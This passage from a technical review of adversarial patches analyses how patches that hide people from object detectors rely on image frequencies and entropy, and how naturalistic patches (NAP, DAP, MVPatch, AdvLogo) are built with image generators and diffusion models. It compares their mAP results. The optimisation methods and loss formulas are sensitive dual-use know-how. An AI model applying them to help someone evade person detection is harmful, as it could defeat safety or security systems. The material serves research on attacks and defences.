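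A square patch 300 pixels wide can hold at most 150 cycles of a wave across its width, because each cycle needs at least one lighter and one darker pixel. If the person wearing it stands far from the camera, the patch may be only 40 pixels wide in the detector's input, which leaves room for at most 20 cycles. The number of pixels in the patch falls from 90,000 to 1,600.

Suppose the patch has 5 pairs of light and dark stripes, and the program shrinks it by averaging pixels. If each pair is 60 pixels wide in the file and 8 pixels wide in the detector's input, about 97% of the contrast remains. With 30 pairs in the same patch, each would be only 1.3 pixels wide in the input. About 30% of the contrast would remain, and the stripes would appear as 10 pairs instead of 30.

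Whether a frequency is high or low therefore depends on whether it is measured against the patch file or the detector's input. Twenty cycles across the patch is a low frequency in a 300-pixel file, but it is the finest detail the input can carry once the patch is 40 pixels wide. A detector could depend on differences between adjacent pixels of its input even if the patch works only through coarse structure in its file.

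A patch that works at a distance cannot rely on the finest detail in its image file. The usual training loop already discourages this by pasting the patch onto people of many sizes. When a person appears small in the image, the finest detail barely affects the detector's score, so optimising that score does little to add such detail, and the total variation penalty tends to remove it.

Many patches nonetheless fail at a distance. *DOEPatch* (2023) tested printed patches in photographs taken at 2 to 4, 5 to 7 and 8 to 10 metres, with 100 images per patch in each range. The patches were weaker in the middle range, and none of them affected the detector in the longest. The paper attributes this to the patches appearing smaller and more blurred. At 9 metres a patch is a third as wide in pixels as at 3 metres, so it can hold only a third as many cycles across its width. But its coarse shapes also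 shrink, and they may no longer match the sizes the detector's filters respond to. Failure at a distance is therefore weak evidence that a patch relied on fine detail.

### Why researchers suspected fine detail

The idea that patches depend on high-frequency detail comes largely from work on classifiers. *High Frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) splits each image into a low-frequency and a high-frequency part by cutting its Fourier transform at a chosen radius. It argues that networks exploit the high-frequency part, which people barely perceive, and that this helps to explain why their behaviour can seem unintuitive. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) examined how networks respond to added noise of different frequencies. A survey, *It Is All About Data* (2023), cites a finding that successful universal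 perturbations consist mainly of high frequencies. A patch is also universal, because one pattern has to work on many images. Unlike a patch, however, a faint perturbation has to stay invisible and doesn't have to survive resizing.

High-frequency noise can defeat detectors. In *NumbOD*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) added faint noise to whole images and steered it towards high frequencies. On COCO, this reduced the mAP of nine detectors from 47–61 to 0.2–5.5. They made the noise separately for each image file, with full access to the detector, and never had to print or photograph it. The attack also directly disrupted the predicted boxes and classes, so these results alone don't show how much the high frequencies contributed.

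In *Local Gradients Smoothing*, Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018) applied the idea to patches. They observed that patches concentrate abrupt pixel changes in one place. Their defence measures the difference between neighbouring pixels, averages it over 15-by-15-pixel blocks, and selects those above a threshold. Within those blocks, it scales down each pixel's value in proportion to how abruptly the image changes there.

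They compared this defence with ordinary filters against two attacks on the classifier Inception v3. The first, LaVAN, optimises a small square of noise for a single image and position. They tested the second, the toaster patch of Brown and colleagues, on 1,000 images that the classifier had labelled "toaster" with at least 90% confidence. The table gives the share of images classified correctly.

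| Processing | No patch | LaVAN, 2% of image | LaVAN, 4% of image | Toaster patch, 10% of image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.61% | 11.00% | 0.78% | 0% |
| Local gradient smoothing | 71.05% | 70.90% | 69.37% | 90.5% |
| Median filter, 3 pixels | 70.59% | 63.90% | 59.81% | 49.10% |
| Gaussian blur, 5 pixels | 61.75% | 59.52% | 55.29% | – |
| JPEG, quality 30 | 70.04% | 45.00% | 22.04% | 45% |

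Blurring made LaVAN patches almost harmless. Accuracy on blurred images with the smaller patch was within about two points of accuracy on blurred images without a patch. LaVAN patches evidently depend on fine detail, as did the classifier patches in Shao's blur test. This is unsurprising because a LaVAN patch stops working if it moves even slightly, so it never had to work at different sizes.

The toaster patch, trained at many sizes and angles, remained more effective. With the median filter, the classifier still mislabelled about half of the images. The toaster patch was at least twice as large as the LaVAN patches, so its size may also have helped.

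Hiding patches for detectors seem more like the toaster patch in this respect. Zheng and colleagues note that smoothing pixels isn't enough to remove most current patches, because attackers train them with a total variation penalty. In their benchmark, they kept Naseer and colleagues' method for finding the patch but filled in the region instead of smoothing it.

### A patch steered towards low frequencies

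Lei and colleagues tried to make hiding patches work better on people who appear small in the image by making the patches rely more on low frequencies. Shrinking an image removes mostly high frequencies, so they reasoned that such a patch should lose less of its effect. Their method converts the patch into one brightness channel and two colour channels and takes the Fourier transform. It then multiplies each frequency by a weight from a "frequency attention mask" and converts the result back into an ordinary patch. Training adjusts the mask and the patch together.

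The patches were trained on 12,000 COCO photographs and tested on 4,000 others. A person counts as small if their bounding box is less than 0.3 of the image's height, medium if it is between 0.3 and 0.6, and large if it is taller. The table shows the attack success rate on YOLOv3, which includes people the detector would have missed even without a patch.

| Patch | All people | Large | Medium | Small |
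|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.83% | 19.26% | 13.61% | 20.69% |
| Random noise | 21.76% | 23.62% | 16.60% | 25.01% |
| AdvPatch (baseline) | 91.12% | 96.98% | 92.52% | 83.03% |
| Mask for the first seven epochs | 93.68% | 96.75% | 96.41% | 87.21% |
| Mask throughout training | 88.02% | 94.29% | 90.88% | 77.70% |

When the mask was used for the first seven passes through the training photographs, the overall rate rose by 2.56 points. It rose by about 4 points for medium and small people and hardly changed for large ones, as expected from the reasoning about shrinking. The overall gain was similar on RetinaNet (2.53 points) and YOLOv4 (2.13 points), so it is probably not due to chance in one training run.

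The best interpretation of the result is that an early push towards coarse structure leads the optimisation to a better patch. The result doesn't show that low frequencies are sufficient, because the patch could regain fine detail once the mask was dropped after seven epochs. Using the mask throughout training made the patch weaker than the baseline, and Lei and colleagues think this is because the mask suppressed too much frequency information. The mask is also learned, so nothing forces it to favour low frequencies.

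Lei and colleagues also saved the finished patches as JPEG files, which discards some high-frequency detail. The baseline's success rate fell from 91.18% to 83.55%, and from 83.03% to 71.12% on small people. The attack kept most of its effect, but the discarded detail clearly contributed to it. The corresponding figures for their own patch are hard to trust because they match the results for the mask used throughout training to within 0.01 percentage points in every size group, which suggests a copying error in one of the two tables.

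### The answer depends on the training images

Whether an attack relies on high frequencies may depend on the images the network was trained on. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) measured which frequencies of a faint perturbation most affected a classifier's output. Higher frequencies had the most effect on classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images, while low to middle frequencies had the most effect on those trained on ImageNet or a reduced version of it.

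In another experiment, they trained classifiers on images with some frequencies missing. When they removed 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies, accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10 and 35% on ImageNet. Removing nearly all of the highest quarter made little or no difference except on CIFAR-10. They conclude that adversarial examples are neither a high-frequency nor a low-frequency phenomenon, and that experiments centred on CIFAR-10 gave the opposite impression.

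The frequencies a perturbation uses depend on the network as well as the data. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that perturbations made against a model biased towards low frequencies were more concentrated in low frequencies. On CIFAR-10, perturbations remained harmful after filtering removed either their high or their low frequencies. *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* (2020) describes an attack that uses only low frequencies, and cites evidence that the best defended models of the time were nearly as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as undefended ones.

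The answer can also depend on the method of measurement. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compares clean and perturbed images one frequency band at a time, and finds the lowest similarity in the high-frequency parts of low-frequency bands. But its similarity measure, the cosine between the two versions, falls more easily in bands where the clean image is weak, so it doesn't directly measure where the perturbation is strongest.

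Person detectors are usually trained on photographs more like ImageNet's than CIFAR-10's. If the pattern carries over, low and middle frequencies should matter most for them too. This extrapolates from faint perturbations on classifiers to patches on detectors, but it agrees with Lei and colleagues' findings.

### Frequency histograms of five patch types

Naturalistic patches are harder for defences to find than meaningless ones. One explanation is that the high-frequency content of naturalistic patches resembles that of their surroundings, while that of meaningless patches stands out. Zheng and colleagues tested this by plotting how much of each frequency different patches contain.

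Three of the five patch types compared were meaningless: AdvPatch, T-SEA and the repeating AdvTexture pattern. The other two were naturalistic patches showing dogs, one made with a generative adversarial network and the other with a diffusion model (two kinds of image generator). Histograms showed little difference in high-frequency content between the naturalistic and meaningless patches, and the result was the same for patches trained on other detectors.

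Zheng and colleagues then compared the patches using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares images by their features in a trained classifier. The meaningless patches were close to each other, except for the AdvTexture patch trained on YOLOv2, while the naturalistic patches were further away. They conclude that naturalistic patches are hard to defend against because their data distribution differs from that of the patches defences were developed against, not because of high frequencies.

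The histograms are good evidence against the claim that naturalistic patches have less fine detail. A photograph of a dog has plenty, especially in the fur. But the histograms can't show whether either kind of patch needs its fine detail to fool the detector, because the fur might add high-frequency content without contributing to the attack. The naturalistic patches were also much weaker in the same benchmark, so patches with similar amounts of high-frequency content can differ greatly in how well they work.

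A histogram also leaves out phase. Turning an image upside down changes the phases of its waves but leaves every amplitude the same. Wu and colleagues' upside-down poster therefore had the same frequency histogram as the upright one, but it performed poorly. The amount of detail at each frequency cannot explain the difference in performance.

### What a filtering test would show

To find out which frequencies a patch relies on, a researcher has to remove some of them and measure the attack again. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) describes a suitable design, though for faint perturbations on classifiers rather than patches on detectors. One test keeps only the frequencies below a cut-off. Another combines the low frequencies of the adversarial image with the high frequencies of the natural image, or the reverse.

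The same design would suit a hiding patch. The researcher could take the high frequencies from the same patch turned upside down, which would keep the amount of fine detail but change its arrangement. If the patch still hid people, the arrangement of its fine detail would not matter. The researcher would have to repeat the test at several patch sizes, because a patch may depend on fine detail when the person is nearby and only on coarse shapes when the person is far away.

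Maiya and colleagues object to studying adversarial examples by blurring images, because the reverse test is impossible. Removing an image's low frequencies also removes most of what identifies the object. The objection is weaker for patches, since a researcher can filter the patch without altering the person in the image.

Filtering the high frequencies out of a finished patch would show only whether that patch relies on them. To learn whether an attack needs them at all, the attacker would have to train a new patch without them.

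### Evidence from spectral decomposition

*Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this on detectors. It evaluates several defences on videos of people in printed adversarial clothes. The clothes had been made against an undefended Faster R-CNN, so the patterns were not adapted to any defence. One defence, FD-JPEG, removes mainly high frequencies by compressing the image in a similar way to JPEG.

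The compression did not weaken AdvTexture, and the detector's AP was 0.23 before it and 0.19 after. AdvCaT, a camouflage pattern limited to four colours, became a little less effective, with AP rising from 5.94 to 18.81. The detail that this compression removes is therefore not essential to either pattern. Zhang and colleagues point out that such attacks create large blocks of colour, which filters designed for faint noise are unlikely to remove.

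Local gradient smoothing left AP at 0.44 for AdvTexture but raised it to 98.83 for AdvCaT. This method darkens areas with abrupt changes as well as removing high frequencies, so we can't tell which effect defeated AdvCaT. The results suggest that the two patterns work differently, even though both were made against the same kind of detector.

Zhang and colleagues' own defence uses a wavelet transform, which records where each frequency occurs, unlike a Fourier transform of the whole image. At the first level, it measures differences between adjacent pixels. It then averages the pixels in two-by-two blocks and measures differences between neighbouring blocks. The blocks double in width at each further level, so the sixth level compares blocks 32 pixels wide.

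They measured five AdvPatch patches, five pieces of AdvTexture and 16 pieces of ordinary pedestrian photographs. Both kinds of adversarial pattern had significantly larger differences than the photographs at the first five levels. At the sixth, the differences for AdvPatch were about the same as for the photographs. The patches therefore contain unusually strong structure across a wide range of scales, not only the finest.

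The defence blurs any region where these differences exceed a threshold. One test used a Faster R-CNN that had been trained on faint adversarial perturbations to make it more robust, and the attacker optimised each patch with full knowledge of the defence. Without the wavelet step, average precision was 55.46. Searching only the finest level raised it to 75.67, and combining results from up to three levels raised it to 88.00. Fine differences are therefore enough to locate many patches, though the coarser levels help.

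The defence locates a patch but doesn't identify which part of it fools the detector. Once it has found a region, it blurs everything there, including structure at scales that did not trigger the search. The scores also fell when the defence used four or five levels without combining results, but Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the defence blurring harmless parts of the image, so the drop doesn't show that coarse structure in a patch is harmless.

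Zhang and colleagues attacked the defence with a patch whose pixel values were restricted to a narrow band around mid-grey, from 0.415 to 0.585 on a scale from 0 to 1. This kept the patch's wavelet differences below those of ordinary photographs, so the defence could not use them to find it. The faint patch still reduced the AP of a standard Faster R-CNN with the defence from 96.34 to 58.78, and was the strongest of the three attacks they designed.

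Part of this drop could come from covering the body, and Zhang and colleagues give no result for a plain grey square. But the hardened detector had an AP of 92.71 with patches limited to the same range, compared with 96.12 without patches, so covering the body lowered its AP very little. If the same is roughly true of the standard detector, most of the drop came from the pattern. In that case, a patch can fool a detector without unusually strong structure at the scales the defence examines, as long as its weak contrasts are in the right places.

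### Entropy is a different statistic

Some defences look for high entropy instead of high frequency. Shannon entropy measures how unpredictable a pixel's value is:

H = −Σᵥ pᵥ log₂ pᵥ

Here pᵥ is the share of pixels with value v. With 256 possible values, entropy ranges from 0 bits for a flat colour to 8 bits when every value is equally common.

Entropy does not depend on how the pixels are arranged. A smooth ramp through all 256 shades of grey has the maximum entropy of 8 bits but almost no fine detail, while a chequerboard of single black and white pixels has the finest detail possible but an entropy of only 1 bit. In practice, high entropy and fine detail often occur together. Bunzel, Siwakoti and Klause (2023) describe patches as high-entropy regions with many edges and details, so they base their patch finder on edges.

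In *Jedi*, Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues (2023) compared 50-by-50-pixel pieces of patches and natural images. The patch pieces had a mean entropy at least 30% higher, though the two distributions overlapped slightly. When they trained a patch from a uniform starting image, its entropy quickly rose above that of natural images and came close to that of random noise. They suggest that a patch may need high entropy because it has to fit a lot of information into a small area.

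To test this, they limited the patch's entropy during training. The program checked the entropy at regular intervals. If it was too high, the program replaced some colours with the most similar ones already in the patch, keeping whichever replacement preserved the most attack strength. On a classification task, the attack's success rate fell from 64% to 8%.

The limit badly weakened that attack, but this doesn't show that every strong patch needs high entropy. A patch with three colours has an entropy of at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, which is far below the limits of 7 and 5 bits that Tarchoun and colleagues tried. Yet Li and colleagues produced effective patches by repainting existing strong ones in a few base colours taken from the surroundings. AdvCaT, with four colours and at most 2 bits, reduced an undefended Faster R-CNN's AP to 0.32 on computer-rendered people, although the pattern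 covered all their clothing. Resizing and lighting add intermediate colours before the image reaches the detector, so the patch's entropy would be somewhat higher by then. The fall to 8% may be due as much to the way the program merged colours, or to the classification task, as to any general need for entropy.

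## How are recognisable patches made, and what does the constraint cost?

An attacker who wants a patch to show a dog or a painting has to restrict the optimisation. Some attackers use an image generator that outputs mostly realistic pictures. Others penalise differences between the patch and a chosen picture, or guide a diffusion model with a text prompt.

### Why a restriction should cost something

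Let J(P) be the average detector score with patch P, which the attacker wants to make as low as possible. If A is the set of all patches and N is the set of those that look natural, then

min J(P) over N ≥ min J(P) over A

because every patch in N is also in A. If the best patch of all happened to be a dog, an unrestricted attacker could use it too.

A similar result holds for attackers who minimise J(P) + λ · D(P), where D is the patch's distance from a chosen picture and λ is the weight on resemblance. Let P₁ and P₂ be the best patches for a smaller weight λ₁ and a larger weight λ₂. Each is at least as good as the other at its own weight:

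J(P₁) + λ₁D(P₁) ≤ J(P₂) + λ₁D(P₂)

J(P₂) + λ₂D(P₂) ≤ J(P₁) + λ₂D(P₁)

Adding these inequalities gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(D(P₂) − D(P₁)) ≤ 0, so P₂ is at least as close to the picture as P₁. The first inequality then gives J(P₁) ≤ J(P₂), so P₂ is no stronger an attack than P₁.

We can't tell from this argument how much the constraint weakens the attack, and it may not weaken it at all. The argument also holds only if the optimiser finds the best patch in each set, which real optimisers often fail to do. In the CAPGen experiments, for example, optimising a patch from scratch in three fixed colours gave a weaker attack than repainting an AdvPatch in the same colours. A restriction can even help the search, as when Lei and colleagues got a stronger patch by applying a frequency mask for only the first seven epochs.

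Finally, the argument compares patches only by their scores on the source detector. A restricted patch may do better than an unrestricted one on another detector or in front of a camera. In *AdvLogo*, Miao, Li and colleagues (2024) found that AdvPatch beat their naturalistic patches on all seven source detectors, but for only four of the seven when they averaged the scores on the other detectors.

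Researchers disagree about how much effectiveness a patch must lose to look natural. Hu and colleagues, whose naturalistic patches are known as NAP, think a trade-off is inevitable because detectors learn from large collections of photographs to ignore most naturally occurring distortions, and a more natural patch is closer to what they already ignore. Miao and colleagues instead hypothesise that the images of any subject include some that fool a detector. If so, some pictures that people would recognise as dogs would be strong patches, and the difficulty would be finding them.

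### Searching an image generator

NAP uses a generative adversarial network (GAN). Its generator turns a list of random numbers, called a latent vector, into a picture. During training, a second network learns to distinguish these pictures from real photographs, while the generator learns to produce pictures that the second network classifies as real.

Hu and colleagues freeze a trained generator G and search for a latent vector z whose picture hides people. The patch is P = G(z), and the loss L combines a detector score with total variation, as in AdvPatch. The score is the highest product of objectness and "person" probability in each photograph. The program computes how the loss changes with each pixel, then uses the generator to work out how it changes with each number in z. It updates z and limits every element to a fixed range:

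z ← clip(z − η∇L, −τ, τ)

Here η is the step size and τ is the bound. Most experiments used BigGAN, which can generate a chosen class of object, with the class set to dog. Its latent vector has 120 elements, while its 128-by-128-pixel picture has 49,152 colour values. Changing one element can alter the whole dog, so the attacker can't adjust pixels independently.

Loosening the bound makes a patch stronger but less realistic. BigGAN was trained with latent vectors drawn from a standard normal distribution, in which 99.7% of values lie between −3 and 3, so vectors near zero tend to give the most realistic pictures. Hu and colleagues made five patches whose latent vectors had different largest values and asked ten people to rank them. The patches with larger values looked less natural and lowered mAP more. The default bound of 50 allows values far outside the range used in training, so it only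 loosely guarantees realism.

In *DAP*, Guesmi, Ding and colleagues (2023) repeated the method on YOLOv3-tiny. With a tight bound (τ = 1), mAP was 23.43. With a loose bound (τ = 100), it fell to 13.21, but the patch looked unrealistic. Adding noise, rotation and creases to the training raised mAP to 29.82 with the tight bound and 21.53 with the loose one.

Restricting the search to images a generator can produce may also make it harder to find a patch that survives changes of view. When Hu and colleagues trained a patch under all their simulated distortions together, mAP under those distortions was 60.44, barely below the 63.37 for a patch trained without any. The extra training also weakened the patch on undistorted photographs, raising mAP from 8.67 to 14.99. They suspect that the latent space is too limited to contain a patch that withstands all the distortions. That is plausible, but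 they did not test an unrestricted patch the same way, and it might have failed too.

Using a generator doesn't guarantee a recognisable patch either. *AdvART* (Guesmi, Bilasco and colleagues, 2023) reports that several attempts to make NAP patches from different starting vectors produced unrealistic patterns, with both the BigGAN and StyleGAN generators.

### Staying close to a chosen picture

An attacker can do without a generator by changing the pixels directly and adding a penalty for distance from a chosen picture. MVPatch, the method of Zhou and colleagues, adds up the squared pixel differences between the patch p and the picture s:

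L = objectness + λ · E_t ‖t(p) − t(s)‖² + 2.5 · TV(p) + 0.01 · NPS(p)

E is the average over random rotations, flips and crops t, which are applied to both images. The objectness term averages the scores of five YOLO detectors, so one patch has to work against all of them.

DAP and AdvART use cosine similarity, which treats the two images as long lists of numbers and measures whether they point in the same direction. DAP's penalty is

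L_sim = −( Σ pᵢsᵢ / (√Σpᵢ² · √Σsᵢ²) )²

where i runs over the pixels. Making the whole patch darker by a constant factor leaves this value unchanged. The patch starts as random values, and the resemblance term improves much faster than the detection term, so Guesmi and colleagues square the similarity to keep it from dominating. (The formula printed in AdvART squares the negative similarity instead, which would reward a patch for being unlike the picture. Presumably the program used something closer to DAP's version.)

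In the DAP experiments, a patch resembling a dog left YOLOv3-tiny with an mAP of 6.54. When Guesmi and colleagues removed the similarity term, the patch turned into a noisy pattern and mAP fell to 2.54. For this dog and this detector, requiring resemblance therefore weakened the attack by only four points of mAP.

How the attacker measures resemblance also matters. AdvART compared cosine similarity with mean squared pixel error in attacks on YOLOv4-tiny. The squared-error patch reduced the detector's mAP to 14 and had a structural similarity to the original artwork of 0.88, where 1 means identical. The cosine patch reduced mAP to 8.81 and had a similarity of 0.95, so it was both a stronger attack and closer to the artwork. The squared-error optimisation probably stopped at a poor local solution, since a looser constraint alone should have produced a stronger attack.

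Zhu, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *TPatch*, point out two other problems with measuring distance in pixels. The size of the penalty varies greatly with the chosen picture, and outlines tend to fade, leaving the image blurry. Their patches, which an acoustic signal aimed at the camera can switch on, use a different penalty:

L_content = ‖φ(s) − φ(p)‖² / (C · H · W)

Here φ is the feature map at one layer of a trained image classifier, and C, H and W are its dimensions. This penalty preserves the picture's general content and layout but lets its colours, textures and exact shapes vary more. If detectors depend heavily on local structure, that freedom should help an attacker. However, Zhu and colleagues show a comparison of appearance, which doesn't establish that the attack is stronger.

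### The cost as the weight rises

Zhou and colleagues varied λ in MVPatch and measured mean mAP over eight detectors, three of which they had not used to make the patch. Their naturalness score, which combines cosine similarity and pixel distance, is 0 for a grey or random-noise patch and 100 for the picture itself. The table gives results for most of the values they tried, along with the mean mAP for the patch they made with a weight of 0.

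| Patch | Distance from picture | Naturalness score | Mean mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | – | – | 25.35 |
| λ = 1 | 4.63 | 35.59 | 32.30 |
| λ = 1.5 | 3.73 | 56.77 | 34.39 |
| λ = 1.75 | 3.44 | 62.48 | 33.13 |
| λ = 2 | 3.12 | 68.14 | 33.98 |
| λ = 2.25 | 2.82 | 72.97 | 37.49 |
| λ = 2.5 | 2.53 | 76.08 | 36.63 |
| λ = 3 | 1.99 | 81.01 | 39.69 |
| Unaltered picture | 0 | 100 | 65.70 |
| Grey | 6.01 | 0 | 74.05 |

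As λ rises from 1 to 3, the naturalness score more than doubles, while mean mAP rises by about seven points. Based on feedback from 20 participants, the threshold for looking natural is a score of about 75, which the patch reaches at λ = 2.5. At that weight, it keeps about 77% of the unconstrained patch's advantage over a grey patch.

If the restricted-set argument is right, raising λ should never reduce resemblance or strengthen the attack. The resemblance results fit this, and the attack results mostly do. The exceptions are slight dips in mAP, meaning a stronger attack, between λ = 1.5 and 1.75 and again between 2.25 and 2.5. These dips don't refute the argument, because the optimisation may not have found the best patch at each weight and it wasn't minimising mAP over the eight detectors. They do suggest that differences of about a point between neighbouring weights mean little.

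About half of the total rise in mAP occurs between weights of 0 and 1, where the patch is still far from looking natural. Going from a rough resemblance to a convincing one raises mAP by only a few more points.

The score compares a patch with one particular picture, so a perfect photograph of a different dog could score badly. The 20 participants calibrated the score only for the pictures they saw, and the threshold of 75 may not apply to others.

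### Guiding a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. To make a new image, it starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time, usually following a text prompt. Many of these models work on a compressed version of the image, called a latent, and decode it into pixels at the end.

In *Diffusion to Confusion*, Lin, Chu and colleagues (2023) use a diffusion model to keep the patch close to a natural picture. They start with a picture generated from a prompt. In each round, they add noise to it up to the halfway level, then remove the noise in three steps with the same prompt. They paste the result onto photographs of people, measure the detector's score and backpropagate through the denoising steps to update the patch.

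In their tests, a strong condition such as text was crucial, because without it the patch stopped looking natural during the search. They also found that the added noise gave the optimisation more directions to try. *Natural Adversarial Patch Generation Method Based on Latent Diffusion Model* (2023) takes a related approach and also reports more natural patches with competitive attack performance.

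AdvLogo keeps the prompt fixed and searches for a better starting noise. This noise should follow a normal distribution, and changing it directly produced visibly worse pictures. Miao and colleagues therefore take its Fourier transform, change the frequency values within a fixed limit and transform the result back. Each frequency value affects every point of the noise, so the changes are spread out and disturb the distribution less. These frequencies belong to the starting noise, so the method doesn't show which frequencies in the finished patch fool the detector.

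They also alter a second input. At each step, the model predicts the noise once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and combines the two:

ε = ε_empty + ω(ε_prompt − ε_empty)

where ω sets how strongly the picture follows the prompt. AdvLogo leaves the numbers representing the prompt alone and adjusts those representing the empty prompt, but only at the first denoising step. To save memory, it treats the noise predictions at all later steps as constants when computing the gradient.

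In *Prompt-Guided Environmentally Consistent Adversarial Patch*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2024) tried to make patches match their surroundings by using prompts such as "a picture full of leaf-like green color". When they optimised the starting noise without further constraints, the patch gradually stopped matching the prompt. They added one penalty for changes in the attention between parts of the image and words in the prompt, and another for moving away from the original denoised latent. Larger penalties made the patch look more natural but weakened the attack, as in the MVPatch sweep.

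This drift suggests that recognisable content does not help a patch to hide people. If looking like leaves or a dog helped, the optimisation would tend to preserve the resemblance, but it needs extra loss terms to do so. The evidence is indirect, because most changes to a latent may spoil a picture whether or not its content is useful.

### Does it matter which picture the patch shows?

Several studies each used a single method to make patches of different subjects. The table gives mAP on the source detector, so a lower number means a stronger attack. The studies used different patch sizes and scoring, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

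| Method | Detector | mAP by subject |
|---|---|---|
| NAP | YOLOv2 | dog 12.06, bulbul 23.4 |
| NAP | YOLOv3-tiny | dog 10.02, penguin 12.57 |
| NAP | YOLOv4-tiny | dog 8.67, peacock 25.16 |
| DAP | YOLOv3 | dog 32.63, cat 38.87, bike 45.46 |
| DAP | YOLOv3-tiny | dog 6.54, bike 18.43, cat 42.67 |
| AdvART | YOLOv4-tiny | five artworks, 8.81 to 15.14 |
| AdvLogo, "8k" prompt | YOLOv2 | tree 31.21, dog 37.60 |
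| AdvLogo, "portrait" prompt | YOLOv2 | dog 34.54, tree 40.50 |

The choice of picture can greatly affect how well a recognisable patch works. On YOLOv3-tiny, DAP's cat patch left mAP 36 points higher than its dog patch, making it a much weaker attack. Requiring the patch to resemble a dog only slightly reduced the attack's effectiveness, but that result does not hold for every picture.

Dogs were the strongest subject in every NAP and DAP comparison, but this does not establish that dogs make good patches. The dog was the main subject in both studies, and Hu and colleagues mention that they optimised their main set of patches further for better performance. They may not have done the same for the birds. Hu and colleagues also tried anime faces on YOLOv4-tiny, with mAP between 34.34 and 40.24, but these came from a different generator, StyleGAN2, so the subject was not the only change.

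The ranking of subjects also changes with the detector and the prompt. DAP's cat patch was stronger than its bike patch on YOLOv3 but much weaker on YOLOv3-tiny. With AdvLogo, the tree was stronger than the dog when the prompt ended in "8k" and weaker when it ended in "portrait". Miao and colleagues suggest that some subjects may be inherently better, because the dog had a stronger average effect on six other detectors. With the two prompts, the dog patches reduced average mAP to 44.13 and 48.99, compared with 54.00 and 52.49 for the tree patches. This is some evidence that the subject affects how well a patch transfers to other detectors, but it comes from four patches, all made on YOLOv2.

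The results for MVPatch's two pictures, a person and a sunflower, differ less. The patches made from them against all five YOLO detectors left mean mAPs of 32.2 and 35.2 over the eight test detectors. Even this gap may not come from the subject, because the stronger patch may have had a looser constraint. Its cosine similarity to its picture is 97.91%, close to the 97.87% in the sweep at λ = 1.25 and well below the 99.30% at λ = 2.5, the stated setting.

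A patch doesn't have to depict an object to be effective. Li and colleagues' leaf-like patch left YOLOv5 with an mAP of 16.00, and patches generated from prompts for a desert grid and an ocean-like pattern left an average of 19.9. A grey patch left 79.95. Most of these results come from a single patch per subject and setting, so a proper test of the effect of subject would need several pictures of each subject and repeated training runs.

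### The same subject without the optimised detail

Guesmi and colleagues ran a stronger test in DAP of whether a naturalistic patch fools the detector because of its subject or because of its optimisation against the detector. They trained a patch with the similarity term but without the detection term. It came to look very like the chosen picture and had no noticeable effect on the detector, although they don't give a figure for the effect.

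AdvLogo reports that an image of a dog, generated from the prompt without any optimisation, left YOLOv2 with an mAP of 67.52. Zhou and colleagues measured 67.75 on the same dataset with a plain grey square, so the dog image seems to have had little effect beyond covering part of the person. The table shows the results of optimising different inputs to the diffusion model, as measured by Miao and colleagues.

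| What the attack changed | YOLOv2 (source) | Mean of six other detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.52 | 73.92 |
| Empty-prompt input | 61.40 | 71.70 |
| Starting noise | 39.82 | 55.42 |
| Both | 37.60 | 44.13 |

The prompt was the same throughout, so the presence of a dog can't explain the drop of about 30 points. But the optimisation may have changed more than the dog's texture. New starting noise can change the dog's pose, shape or background, and any of these might affect the detector. Similarly, changing the latent vector in NAP can alter the whole animal.

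MVPatch comes closer to isolating the detail, because its penalty ties each pixel to the corresponding pixel in the picture. With the layout largely fixed, optimisation at λ = 2.5 still lowered mean mAP by 29 points. But by the distances in the sweep, the patch was 42% as far from its picture as a blank grey square was, though still within the range that participants generally considered natural.

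These results suggest that the altered detail causes most of the effect and that the dog picture contributes little itself. They don't rule out that some pictures work better than others, for example because their edges and textures need less alteration. An attacker could test this by subtracting the original picture from an MVPatch or DAP patch and adding the difference to plain grey or to a different picture. If the difference hid people equally well on any background, the picture would contribute nothing to the attack. If it worked only on the original picture, the detector would be responding to the combination.

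## Which kind succeeds more often, on the same detector, on others and in print?

On the detector it was trained against, a meaningless patch usually beats a naturalistic one. On other detectors its lead shrinks and sometimes reverses, and the few direct comparisons of printed patches are too uneven to show which kind works better. Most of these comparisons come from researchers who were also presenting their own patch, so a rival method's score depends partly on how well they retrained it.

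### On the detector the patch was made for

Hu et al. and Li et al. both compared AdvPatch with naturalistic patches on the INRIA pedestrian photographs. The naturalistic methods were NAP, which searches an image generator, and DAP, which keeps the patch close to a chosen picture. The table gives mAP for each detector.

| Detector | AdvPatch (Hu) | NAP (Hu) | AdvPatch (Li) | NAP (Li) | DAP (Li) |
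|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 2.13 | 12.06 | 10.29 | 23.80 | 43.70 |
| YOLOv3 | 22.51 | 34.93 | 33.73 | 57.12 | 68.07 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 8.74 | 10.02 | – | – | – |
| YOLOv4 | 12.89 | 22.63 | 15.53 | 69.50 | 20.09 |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 3.25 | 8.67 | – | – | – |
| YOLOv5s | – | – | 31.60 | 36.94 | 27.62 |
| YOLOv5m | – | – | 19.80 | 64.94 | 30.06 |
| Faster R-CNN | 39.41 | 42.47 | 6.50 | 17.37 | 63.19 |

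AdvPatch beat NAP on every detector in both studies and lost to DAP only on YOLOv5s. In the tests by Li and colleagues, the average scores were 19.58 for AdvPatch, 42.12 for DAP and 44.95 for NAP, compared with 81.84 for a grey square (lower scores mean stronger attacks). The naturalistic patches, DAP and NAP, therefore worked as attacks but were much weaker than AdvPatch.

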